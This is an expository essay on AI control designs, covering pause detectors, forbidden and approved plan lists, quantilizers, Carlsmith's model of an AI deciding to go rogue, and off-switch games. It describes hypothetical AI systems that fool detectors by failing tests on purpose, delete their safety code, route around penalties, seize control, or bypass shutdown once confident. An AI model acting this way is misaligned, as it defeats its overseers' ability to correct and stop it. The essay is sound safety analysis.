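Security professionals have a further reason to repair flaws that look harmless. Ed Felten's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, written for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes companies that sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. They assumed that any replies would go nowhere, but a man registered the domain and began to receive them, along with bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole. A crash may do no damage, but it shows that they were wrong about how their code behaves, and they can't tell what else they are wrong about.

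Bridges are a good counterexample to this argument. If any failure in an extreme case proved a general fault, no bridge would be sound, because every bridge would collapse under a thousand times its rated load. Nobody calls this a flaw, since it shows only that steel has finite strength.

The usual reply is that a load, unlike an attacker, does not look for the weak beam, so engineers can estimate the traffic and add a margin. The AI researcher Stuart Russell points out that civil engineers have no separate discipline for bridges that stay up, since that is part of building bridges. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* extends his comparison, arguing that an AI system built slightly wrong is like a bridge that looks for weaknesses that would bring it down and then hides them. A safety margin is of little use there, because the stress will fall wherever the margin is thinnest.

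This reply defends the premise for some extreme failures but not others, depending on what the extreme condition contributes. An enormous load causes the bridge to collapse, and the steel has no suppressed tendency to fall under ordinary loads. But if a system seizes other people's computers as soon as it has an internet connection, the connection has only removed an obstacle. The system would already have seized them if it could, so the extreme case has exposed a general flaw. A system that runs out of memory when it suddenly learns every fact is more like the bridge. Developers who find an extreme failure therefore still have to work out whether the system was searching for the harmful result.

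### A search that finds nothing

A search can find harmful inputs that would otherwise almost never occur. MIRI's dialogue describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. If a billion inputs a second arrive without regard to which ones are harmful, the program will run correctly until the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program and searches for a harmful input may find one in an afternoon.

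The same contrast appears with the 1,000 routes out of the air-gapped room. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is open, and a system that searches all of them will find it. A system that isn't searching could find an open route only by accident. If it accidentally tries one route at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it open, and ten such accidents on different routes raise the chance to about 1 per cent. The barriers are identical in both cases. To get the searching system's chance down to 1 per cent by improving the barriers alone, the engineers would have to make each route a hundred times less likely to be open.

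This explains why a search for a way out is dangerous, but the premise says that the search is a bug even when every route is closed. Arbital argues that everything that happens inside the computer results from the developers' own choices, and that a search that finds nothing wastes computing power. The second reason is weak, since developers tolerate plenty of wasted computation. A better reason is the one behind OpenBSD's attitude to crashes. If a system has looked for a way out, its developers were wrong about what it was pursuing, and they found out when the search happened to do no harm. The system may look again when it is more capable and has more routes to try.

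The premise should count a search as a fault only if the system would act on the result against its developers' wishes. Schneier approves of students who look for ways to steal a car, because they needn't use what they find. An AI system that looks for holes in an air gap and reports them to the engineers is also doing useful work. A self-driving car that predicts what would happen if it mounted the pavement, and rejects the plan for that reason, does not have a bug.

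With that restriction, the comparison with computer security holds for any system that is already looking for a way past its barriers, as a thief would. It is less apt for the process that produces the system. Anderson and Needham distinguish programming "Satan's computer", which a malicious opponent controls, from the everyday task of programming Murphy's, where things merely go wrong. A training procedure is not a malicious opponent, so it fits the second case. But MIRI's dialogue argues that the danger comes from optimisation more than from malice. Training favours whatever scores well, so it can favour a loophole in the scoring even if no opponent has looked for one.

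Accidents also deserve attention. In a comment on Schneier's essay, Pat Cahalan agreed that intelligent attacks are a distinct kind of failure, but added that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely, so in practice it can be better to listen to the engineer than to the security expert. AI developers who spend all their effort on hypothetical escapes could neglect ordinary malfunctions that hurt people.

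Another difference favours AI developers. They build the system that might look for a way past their barriers, so in principle they can build one that doesn't, whereas a bank can't decide whether thieves exist.

### "Why not write different code instead?"

The argument is weakest on whether the developers can do this in practice. Yudkowsky asks the question as though the answer were obvious, but Arbital's page on the non-adversarial principle calls implementing the principle "a major open problem". As in the coffee example, a useful search brings an unwanted one with it. If the developers add a rule that gives the machine the goal of shutting down when somebody presses the button, it may first build a second machine to keep fetching the coffee. Keeping the machine from considering the button at all is also difficult, because an accurate model of the room includes the button.

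The word "write" is also a problem, because nobody writes the weights of a neural network. People wrote every line of the shuttle's software, so NASA's programmers could have opened it and corrected the calendar. A neural network's developers choose its training data and objective, but they can't delete a search for a way out afterwards unless they can first find it.

Even where different code is possible, it may cost more than developers will pay, as it did for the shuttle. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in a second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). Amber, the philanthropist, has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries, and she hopes to add security in a couple of weeks. Coral tells her to expect at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and calls even this very optimistic. She says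 OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers can't check that much code as carefully as they require. She also points out that anyone who discovers a quick way to build something carefully gives competitors an even quicker way to build it carelessly. She accepts that fixing bugs as they turn up is reasonable when the software can't destroy anything important. An advanced AI system could, so its developers would have to do all the extra work, while their rivals might not.

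The most convincing support for the premise would be a working system that does useful work in the world at large, with an explanation of why its search never extends to its off switch or its barriers. Researchers have proposed candidates, such as machines that choose only among approved plans and machines whose goals include being corrected by their operators. For a neural network, the explanation might take a form that Yudkowsky sketches near the end of MIRI's first dialogue. Some settings of the weights would produce a network that works out how to kill its programmers. The developers would identify a property *P*, show that training on their chosen objective reaches only settings that have *P*, and show that no setting with *P* produces such a network. He admits that even this is too loose, since it still describes some of the facts in terms of what the developers hope to avoid.

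Until somebody fills in *P*, the other four premises support a narrower conclusion than the one Yudkowsky draws. They give good grounds for distrusting a design that fails the test, particularly one already searching for a way past its barriers. They don't establish that a better design exists, apart from programs that pass by doing nothing useful. Calling a fault a bug suggests that someone could fix it. If nobody can, the argument becomes a reason not to build the system rather than advice to write different code.

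## Designs that block harm and designs that limit action

Developers who can't yet give a system the right goals can still limit where it thinks and acts. These limits often replace barriers that would have worked well enough if the system stayed weak. For example, a system can suspend itself instead of relying on a programmer to press a pause button, follow a list of approved plans instead of avoiding a list of forbidden ones, or choose at random among good actions instead of choosing the best. The limits do better on the omnipotence test than the barriers, which all fail it, but they depend on their own assumptions and make the system less useful.

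### The pause button and the detector

Programmers who watch a system for sudden gains in ability need time to pause it. If they take 30 seconds and the system carries out 100 actions a second, it can use a dangerous new ability 3,000 times before it stops.

Yudkowsky's alternative, a system that detects the gain itself and waits for approval, removes the assumption about speed only if the program completes a check before every action. If the detector instead runs once a second alongside everything else, the system can still act up to 100 times between checks, so the developers have only cut the delay from 30 seconds to one. With a check before every action, it makes no difference whether the gain took a month or a millisecond, because the next action has to wait for the check. The developers then assume only that their program carries out its steps in the right order, which they can verify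 by reading it. This holds even for a neural network, because people write the code that passes its outputs to the outside world.

The check also has to give the right answer, which can require another assumption about the system's power. A detector that counts processors, memory and network connections would catch the contractor's cable but miss a system that had learned to make much better use of the same hardware. A detector that sets test problems would catch that improvement only if the problems required the new ability. Mathematical problems wouldn't reveal that the system had become very persuasive, and a system that recognised the test could fail it deliberately. The developers, who began by assuming that no gain would be too fast for a programmer, now assume that none will be too subtle for the detector, so the design still depends on a limit to what the system can do.

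This assumption is unnecessary if the system has no reason to hide a gain, or to delete the detector the way the more advanced AI in Arbital's example deletes its own safety code. A system whose goals lead it to accept interruption would have no such reason, but then its goals would be keeping it safe and the detector would matter much less.

Yudkowsky says that it "ought to be possible" to detect that something weird has happened, but he doesn't describe a detector. He is probably right about sudden omniscience, which would show up on almost any measure. Gradual gains are harder to detect. Suppose a detector compares the system with its state the day before and ignores changes of less than 5 per cent. A system that improves by 1 per cent a day will be about 38 times as capable after a year without setting off an alarm. If the detector instead compares the system with the last state that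 somebody approved, it will suspend the system after about every five days of operation. If people then need two days to examine each gain, the system will be out of use two days in every seven. Developers can reduce the interruptions by raising the threshold, but the system can then change more between reviews.

A detector that can recognise approved abilities and hold up everything else does not need to recognise new ones. Yudkowsky's wording suggests this design, since he wants the system to pause whenever it has acquired an ability whose use no programmer has yet approved. The developers then need a list of what the system may do.

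### Forbidding plans one at a time

A list of forbidden actions, which is where most people would start, can fail even when it is nearly complete. Suppose there are 200 types of plan by which a system could cause serious harm, and its developers have found and forbidden 199 of them. If the system came up with harmful plans by accident, and each type were equally likely, the list would stop 99.5 per cent of them. But if the system searches for the most effective permitted plan, and the harmful types are the most effective ways to reach its goal, it will choose a harmful plan with or without the list, because one type is still permitted.

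Suppose the system's abilities jump and a million new types of plan become available. If one in a thousand is harmful, there are 1,000 new harmful types, none of which is on the developers' list. The same list that covered 199 of 200 harmful types now covers 199 of 1,200, or about 17 per cent.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how such a list fails. Suppose an AI's best plan for achieving its goal is *X*. The programmers dislike *X*, so they penalize it and any other plans they consider to be of the same kind. The AI's new best plan is then likely to be *X′*, the plan most similar to *X* that doesn't trigger the penalty, because whatever made *X* score well usually makes *X′* score well too.

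The page illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which it administers heroin, so it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it considers inventing a new one. After they manage to penalise the forcible use of any psychoactive drug, it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay people to do it, and later to run an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Once the programmers have penalised persuasion as well, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage and all seems well. It then becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and notices that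 it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

Each penalty stopped the plan the programmers wrote it for, so they had some reason to be encouraged. A developer who counted successful patches would have grown more confident with each one.

According to Arbital, this failure depends on three conditions. The AI must be running some kind of search, so that blocking one result leads it to another. There must be too many similar plans for the programmers to describe them all correctly. The programmers must also be unable to define exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre works because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares is a disguised centre. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't have to keep patching the program's definition of winning.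 However, if an early, badly made chess program kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board, forbidding that might well lead it to throw the queen onto the left edge instead.

Arbital argues that a broad rule meant to replace all the patches, such as "nothing harmful", is short only for people. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the molecules it covers form a very irregular group, and a machine would need a long description to pick them out. A machine that already understood and applied everything people mean by "harmful" could follow the short rule, but its developers would have solved most of the problem before writing the rule.

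Christiano agreed in the comments that the approach fails, but thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise something except for a few penalised cases, because the plan looks "totally doomed". He saw the example as an argument against giving AI systems explicitly defined goals, whereas Yudkowsky saw it as a difficulty that most advanced systems would face. Yudkowsky suggested that they really disagreed about whether such systems would choose the maximum of anything from a rich set of options. Christiano had worked on agents guided by people's approval, and Yudkowsky bet that these would turn out to choose a maximum too once somebody specified them in more detail.

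One advantage of forbidding plans, rather than using an approved list, is that the system can still do anything its developers haven't forbidden, including useful things that nobody has thought of.

### Approving plans

Suppose instead that the developers approve 50 types of plan. When a million new types appear, the approved list still has 50. The system therefore uses none of the 1,000 new harmful types, even though nobody has identified them. Yudkowsky calls this conservative planning.

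Each type of plan on the list covers many particular plans, and a loose description can cover harmful ones, so the number 50 is only as reassuring as the descriptions. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* shows how this can happen when a machine learns the description from examples. Someone thinks of a rule and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule that agrees with these answers is "all odd numbers", but it also allows −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which look nothing like the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower, and "primes from 3 to 19" is narrower still. The narrowest rule, "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", is useless because a machine that followed it could never produce anything new. A conservative learner looks for a fairly simple rule that allows as little as possible.

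The same page gives the example of an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five good burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poison, because none of the ten examples was a poisoned burrito. The developers could add one laced with botulinum toxin, but the AI might still allow ricin, and after an example with ricin it might allow radioactive iodine. A conservative rule allows only burritos that closely resemble the five good ones, none of which contained poison, so the developers don't have to list the poisons. The rule has to describe the burritos themselves and how they were made, because a poisoned burrito may look the same as a safe one in a photograph.

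In the comments, people asked whether this was just a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, with a heavier penalty for false positives than for false negatives. One version of the formula penalised false positives a hundred times as heavily. Yudkowsky answered that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. If none of the ten examples is poisoned, a classifier can sort them all correctly and still accept ricin. The heavier penalty doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to mistakes on the examples and the classifier made none.

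Another suggestion on Arbital was to make whatever is most probably a burrito. Yudkowsky doubted that this was the same as generalising cautiously from sample burritos. He imagined an AI whose bad examples were stale burritos and whose good ones were fresh. If it learned that freshness was the difference, it could make something fresher than any burrito anyone has eaten, which might no longer be food. Still, he thought that cautious generalisation was much simpler than defining an ideal burrito. In a separate Arbital exchange, he said that an ideal definition would probably have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power.

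A system can also be conservative about its methods. To make a burrito, it would buy ingredients from a shop and cook them rather than use nanomachines, even if the result were the same. If another of the AI's rules had a loophole, the AI might find a plan to turn all the matter within reach into pink cars. But that plan would include steps such as taking stars apart, and the AI would not carry them out automatically because they are so unlike anything its users had approved.

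Extra ability can still make an approved type of action more dangerous. Suppose the developers approve "send an email to a supplier" when the system can write only routine orders, and the system later becomes very good at persuasion. The list still has 50 types, but the system can now write an email that persuades the supplier to ship something dangerous. The search now looks for extreme cases inside the approved types instead of gaps between forbidden plans. Arbital acknowledges that a strong enough search may find dangerous instances even in a conservative category.

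Approved steps can also combine into plans that nobody has examined. If each of the 50 types is a single step, and the system may take any ten in sequence, it can make 50¹⁰ plans, or about 9.8 × 10¹⁶. Buying chemicals and heating them may each be acceptable, but some mixtures are unsafe to heat. The developers can close this gap by approving whole plans instead, but they then have far more to approve.

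Arbital suggests the system could flag the unusual steps in a plan and ask its users to approve them before it acts. That works only if the users understand what they are approving. A more ambitious remedy would count a plan as unusual if it were the only ordinary-looking one with the special property the system was searching for. However, every event the AI plans is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it, so a careless version of this rule could stop the AI from doing anything.

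An approved list excludes more harmless plans as the system becomes more capable. Of the million new types of plan, 999,000 are harmless and some may be very valuable, but the system won't use them because they aren't on the list. A reviewer who judged one type an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to judge all million. A company that used an approved list would fall further behind a competitor that only forbade certain plans each time their systems became more capable.

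### A maximiser and a quantilizer

Both kinds of list require people to judge plans, or types of plan, one by one. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a limit that doesn't require this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea, which she presented at a workshop on AI and ethics the following year. She compares it with a maximiser, a system that always picks the action with the highest expected score. A maximiser with the task of winning money on the stock market will crash the market if that would win the most money, because its score counts only money.

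The score is of some use, since actions that win some money are usually reasonable, but it becomes a poor guide at the extreme. *Another view of quantilizers*, which Taylor posted in January 2016, gives the example of a paperclip factory that tends to be more valuable to its owner the more paperclips it makes. A factory that made an extremely large number would probably be very bad for the owner. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something.

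A quantilizer avoids the extreme by choosing at random among high-scoring actions. It starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person in the same position would take it. It ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the top ones that together account for a fraction *q* of the probability. Then it picks one of these at random, favouring the more probable ones. With *q* = 0.01 and a distribution based on human behaviour, it always acts as people do on the best 1 per cent of occasions, as measured by the score.

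Taylor showed that this limits how much harm the system is expected to do. Write γ(*a*) for the probability of an action *a* under the trusted distribution, and *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have a total probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides each by *q* to make the new total 1. All other actions get zero. (If an action straddles the cut-off, it gets only what is left over, which is less than its full share.) So for every action,

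*Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*) / *q*.

Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of following the trusted distribution, so the first is at most 1/*q* times the second.

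To turn this into a risk of catastrophe, let *c*(*a*) be 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other. If people in this position take a catastrophic action one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so at most

10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁴,

or 1 time in 10,000. Over 1,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent. The people themselves would run a risk of about 0.1 per cent over the same number of actions.

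*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. Suppose the heap has a million apples and the rotten one scores highest, perhaps because the score measures weight and the apple is waterlogged. A maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring apples, so it gets the rotten one only 1 time in 10,000.

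### Why cleverness drops out

A cleverer quantilizer ranks actions more accurately, but the bound doesn't depend on the ranking's accuracy. It already allows for the worst case, in which every harmful action is among the best-scoring 1 per cent, so greater intelligence can't make the ranking any worse. New actions don't affect the bound either if the trusted distribution gives them zero probability, because a hundred times zero is still zero. The guarantee stays the same even if *K*, in the omnipotence test's notation, grows without limit.

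More power can still change what a familiar action does. The one-in-a-million figure comes from people with ordinary abilities. If a system can bring about anything it asks for, the trusted distribution includes the requests people casually make, and some of those would be disastrous if granted literally, as the request to the Outcome Pump was. The quantilizer's expected harm would still be at most a hundred times that of people with the same power, but those people might be very dangerous. The bound therefore gives better protection when a system has unlimited knowledge than when it has unlimited options.

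Even where the bound applies, it limits only the chance of a catastrophe. A quantilizer will predictably take a destructive action occasionally, which Yudkowsky would count as a bug. Over 10,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 63 per cent.

### What the bound still assumes

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where the trusted distribution would come from. To be 95 per cent confident that people cause a catastrophe less than once in a million actions, developers would need to see about three million actions in a row without one. A network trained to imitate people would also have to estimate the probabilities of rare actions accurately. If it gave catastrophic actions a probability of 1 in 100,000, when people take them 1 time in a million, the ceiling would rise to 1 in 1,000 per action, and ordinary tests would barely show the error.

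The figure of 9.5 per cent also depends on each catastrophe coming from a single action. Suppose a catastrophe requires three particular steps in a row, and people take all three one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately can make each one up to a hundred times as likely. The upper bound on the catastrophe's probability is then 10⁻⁶ × 100³ = 1, which rules nothing out. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

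The system could instead choose a whole plan, which would multiply the risk by 100 only once. If people have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over 1,000 actions, the quantilizer's chance is at most 10 per cent. This limit is close to 9.5 per cent, but it also covers harm that builds up over several steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops the approach for environments that change in response to an agent's actions, and gives a method of computing the best policy that is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, picking from the best 1 per cent of whole plans is a much weaker selection than picking from the best 1 per cent at every step.

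A further assumption is that actions in the trusted distribution rarely build other optimisers. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if people would find that bizarre. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. Which point matters more depends on whom the system imitates. A grocer almost never writes optimisation software, but a programmer might start an optimiser in one action out of a thousand. With *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer that imitates the programmer could start one in up to one action out of ten.

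Finally, the derivation counts hidden harm but ignores hidden benefits. A clerk who stops work once in a million decisions to report a disease outbreak may do enormous good but scores badly on forms processed. The quantilizer discards the worst-scoring 99 per cent of actions, which may include the report. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends Taylor's result to cover hidden benefits. If an unrecorded benefit can be as large as *b*, the guarantee gets worse by (1/*q* − 1) × *b*, which is 99*b* when *q* = 0.01. If unrecorded benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee. In a forum post from the same year, *When to use quantilization*, Carey thought this unlimited case was the right model for a fully general autonomous task, because its effects could spread so widely.

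### Whether another method would do better

Taylor proved that if developers know only that the trusted distribution has limited expected harm, no method with the same score gives a better guarantee against harm than a quantilizer. Any method that makes some action much more likely than people do risks much more harm, because that action could carry all of it.

A more common approach is to let a system maximise its score minus a penalty for departing from the trusted distribution. *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that developers of language models do something similar when they train on human ratings. They usually measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over everything the model does and so can stay small even when one rare action becomes much more likely. If a model raises the probability of a catastrophic action from one in a million to 1 per cent and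 otherwise behaves as before, its divergence is only about 0.08, compared with 4.6 for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. Yet the model is a hundred times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the quantilizer's bound allows.

The same page suggests drawing *N* actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best, which is simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. If *N* is 100, the system can choose the rotten apple only if it is among the 100 drawn, and the chance of that is again 1 in 10,000.

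Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In a video pinball game, a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. A jumping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned. A car was supposed to reach a finish line quickly, but its score measured how far right it was. Systems trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks. The robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human attempts, did better than these maximisers every time.

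Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the human attempts. The strictest one, with *q* = 0.01, clearly beat imitation with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of these was pinball, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied, so theory would have predicted the best result there. A likely reason for the gap is a lack of data. Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, and the best 1 per cent of those is about four games. *Quantilization*, an online introduction to the subject, accordingly describes the quantilizer more as a theoretical tool than as a practical design.

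### The price of staying close to people

The inequality *Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q* applies to brilliant actions as well as harmful ones. Suppose a plan that would cure a disease is so unusual that people would come up with it one time in a billion. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will find it at most one time in ten million. To have an even chance of finding it, the developers would have to lower *q* to two in a billion or less. The bound on the risk of catastrophe would then be at least 500, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

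A quantilizer is therefore most useful when good actions are uncommon among people but still far more common than catastrophic ones. Developers may also be tempted to keep lowering *q*. *Embedded Agency* compares *q* to a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning. If people cause a catastrophe one time in a million, moving *q* from 0.01 to 0.0001 would probably improve the system's score in every trial the developers had time to run, but it would also raise the maximum chance of catastrophe per action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

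## Designs that rest on what the system wants

Approved lists and quantilizers restrict a system whatever its goals are. Developers can instead work on the goals themselves, so that a system with new powers has no reason to misuse them. Some motives would restrain a system with unlimited power much better than others. The fear of getting caught keeps many people honest, but it wouldn't restrain such a system at all.

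### Deterrence and inhibition

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has a framework for working out when an AI system would go rogue, by which he means seeking power in ways its developers did not intend. The system compares its best rogue plan with its best ordinary one, and the result depends on four factors:

- Satisfaction: how much it values the ordinary option.
- Ambition: how much it values the power it would gain.
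- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain that power.
- Failure aversion: how much it dislikes trying and failing.

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, wants the money on those terms, minds lying and stealing, and fears arrest.

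If *p* is the chance of success, the system goes rogue when

*p* × (ambition − inhibition) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failure) > satisfaction.

Suppose a system has no inhibitions, and going rogue is worth 100 to it if it succeeds and −100 if it fails, while cooperation is worth 90. If *p* is the probability of success, going rogue has an expected value of 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100, which exceeds 90 only if *p* is above 0.95.

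If the system's chance of winning, *p*, is one half, going rogue is worth 0 to it, so developers who hold *p* near that level seem to have a wide margin. The system cooperates just as reliably when *p* is 94 per cent as when it is 10 per cent, so its good record doesn't show how close it is to the threshold for rebelling. With unlimited power, *p* is 1, and the system rebels even though its motives haven't changed. The design fails the omnipotence test because its safety depended on the system being unsure it would win.

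Developers could try to make cooperation more attractive, say by raising its value to 101, which would be enough if success were still worth 100. But success is probably worth more to a system that can bring about any outcome, because the system can do more with its power than before.

Inhibition looks more promising because it doesn't depend on the odds of success. If the rogue plan requires things the system dislikes, and these reduce its value by 20, then even certain success is worth only 80, and the system keeps cooperating. But the figure of 20 applies only to that plan. Carlsmith points out that a system with a very wide variety of ways to take over can probably find one that its inhibitions allow. Suppose one plan in a thousand avoids most of what the system dislikes, so that its value falls by only 5. That plan is worth 95, which is better than cooperating. A system with ten plans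 to choose from has about a 1 per cent chance of finding such a plan, and a system with 10,000 will almost certainly find one. The AI that gave people drugs got past its programmers' penalties in the same way, except that here the penalties are part of the system's own motives.

Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that this argument, if sound, applies even to an AI that conforms perfectly to human ideals of virtue, because such an AI would look for a virtuous way to take over. To prevent this, an inhibition would have to be against holding that kind of power at all, not just against the lying or killing that usually leads to it.

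The inhibition must also have the right weight. An inhibition of 20 no longer restrains the system once success is worth more than 110. No benefit could outweigh an absolute prohibition, but if lying is absolutely forbidden, even a one-in-a-billion chance that a sentence counts as a lie outweighs any good the sentence could do, and the system may end up saying nothing. Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea and that the weights should be finite. But a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite inhibition, so to pass the omnipotence test, the system's ambition would have to be limited as well.

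He is more hopeful about motives that concern actions rather than results. A system with such a motive checks each action against its instructions and refrains from any that doesn't follow them. It isn't trying to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime, just as a person with a strict rule against lying won't tell one lie today to avoid telling five next week. So it would obey an order to shut down, even though it could follow no instructions afterwards. Its decision doesn't depend on the odds of success, so unlimited power would not by itself remove the motive.

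Two assumptions remain. The habit has to carry over from training to situations that the developers did not foresee, and it has to hold even when the instructions set a distant goal. A system told to make as much money as possible over ten years will search for ways to do so, including ways around every constraint that hinders it. Carlsmith accepts that people will want systems that can follow such orders, and asks only that a system be safe in the setting and at the level of ability in which people actually use it.

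### Exactly the right values

A system needs no inhibitions if it has no wish to do harm. Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if it wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so that they could leave it in charge without ever correcting it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes building a sovereign as one of two ways to succeed at alignment. The other is building an AI that people can stop and redirect if it goes wrong.

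A sovereign would use unlimited power well, so it passes the test in the most demanding of the three ways, but it would not give the power back. Carlsmith observes that on the most straightforward reading a sovereign does take over the world, because more power makes long-term goals easier to achieve, whether they are good or bad. It would let people shut it down only if they would actually be better off without it.

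The remaining assumption is that the system's values are exactly right, and small errors in them matter more as its power grows. Suppose a system divides resources among ten things people need, but its goals leave out one of them, clean water. While it controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, it takes at most 1 per cent of the water for other purposes, and people can make up the difference. If it controls everything, it takes all the water, and people die of thirst. Carlsmith agrees more generally that if a system pursues slightly wrong long-term goals hard enough, the result is roughly worthless by human standards.

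Nobody knows how to write down the right values. Yudkowsky has suggested an informal target, "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* concedes that this doesn't look expressible as a simple function of what a machine observes. A rule for learning human values from evidence would probably be much simpler than the values themselves, so the page doesn't ask programmers to write those out in full. As of 2017, though, critics had immediately found a fatal flaw in every formal proposal for such a rule. Astral Codex Ten says nobody realistically expects to get a sovereign on the first try, or even the thousandth.

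Carlsmith also objects that even if a perfectly benevolent AI dictator were possible, handing it the world would not clearly be the ideal outcome. He would rather people stay in control and get safe help from machines.

That calls for a corrigible system, one whose developers can recover from being wrong about its values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) lists four conditions from *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015). The system should have an incentive to shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press or to press the button itself. It should want to build other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands.

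### Not knowing what people want

*Corrigibility*, by Soares and colleagues, treated deference as something to add to a system's goals. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley tried to get deference from ordinary decision-making. In their approach, called an assistance game, a machine tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what it is, and learns about it from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown.

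In their game, a robot has an action in mind and three choices. It can act at once, which bypasses human oversight. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait, in which case a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the human knows which it is and chooses sensibly, the robot's choices are worth:

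- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot defers because it wants to know whether its action is good for the human, and it can learn this from her decision. If she lets it continue, the action must be good, and if she stops it, the action must be bad. The robot doesn't need a separate rule of obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

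They also proved that the advantage of deferring disappears when the robot is no longer uncertain. If it knows the action is worth +10, it gets 10 whether it acts or defers. If it knows the action is worth −20, it gets 0 whether it switches itself off or defers. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* likewise finds that the robot has no incentive to defer once it is fully updated, meaning it has learned all it can about what the human wants.

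A tie wouldn't matter much if people never made mistakes. Suppose, though, that the human makes the wrong choice with some fixed probability, whether the action is good or bad. The robot then has to weigh her mistakes against its own, and it tolerates fewer of hers as it grows more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Human error rate above which it stops deferring |
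|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.99% | 9.997 | 9.999 | 0.02% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

At 99.99 per cent confidence, the robot bypasses anyone who errs more often than about once in 5,000 decisions, and at 100 per cent it bypasses anyone who ever errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

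Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, so its slope π′ measures how closely her decisions follow her interests. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns more, σ² and the first term shrink towards zero. The loss from being overruled by mistake remains, so Δ becomes negative.

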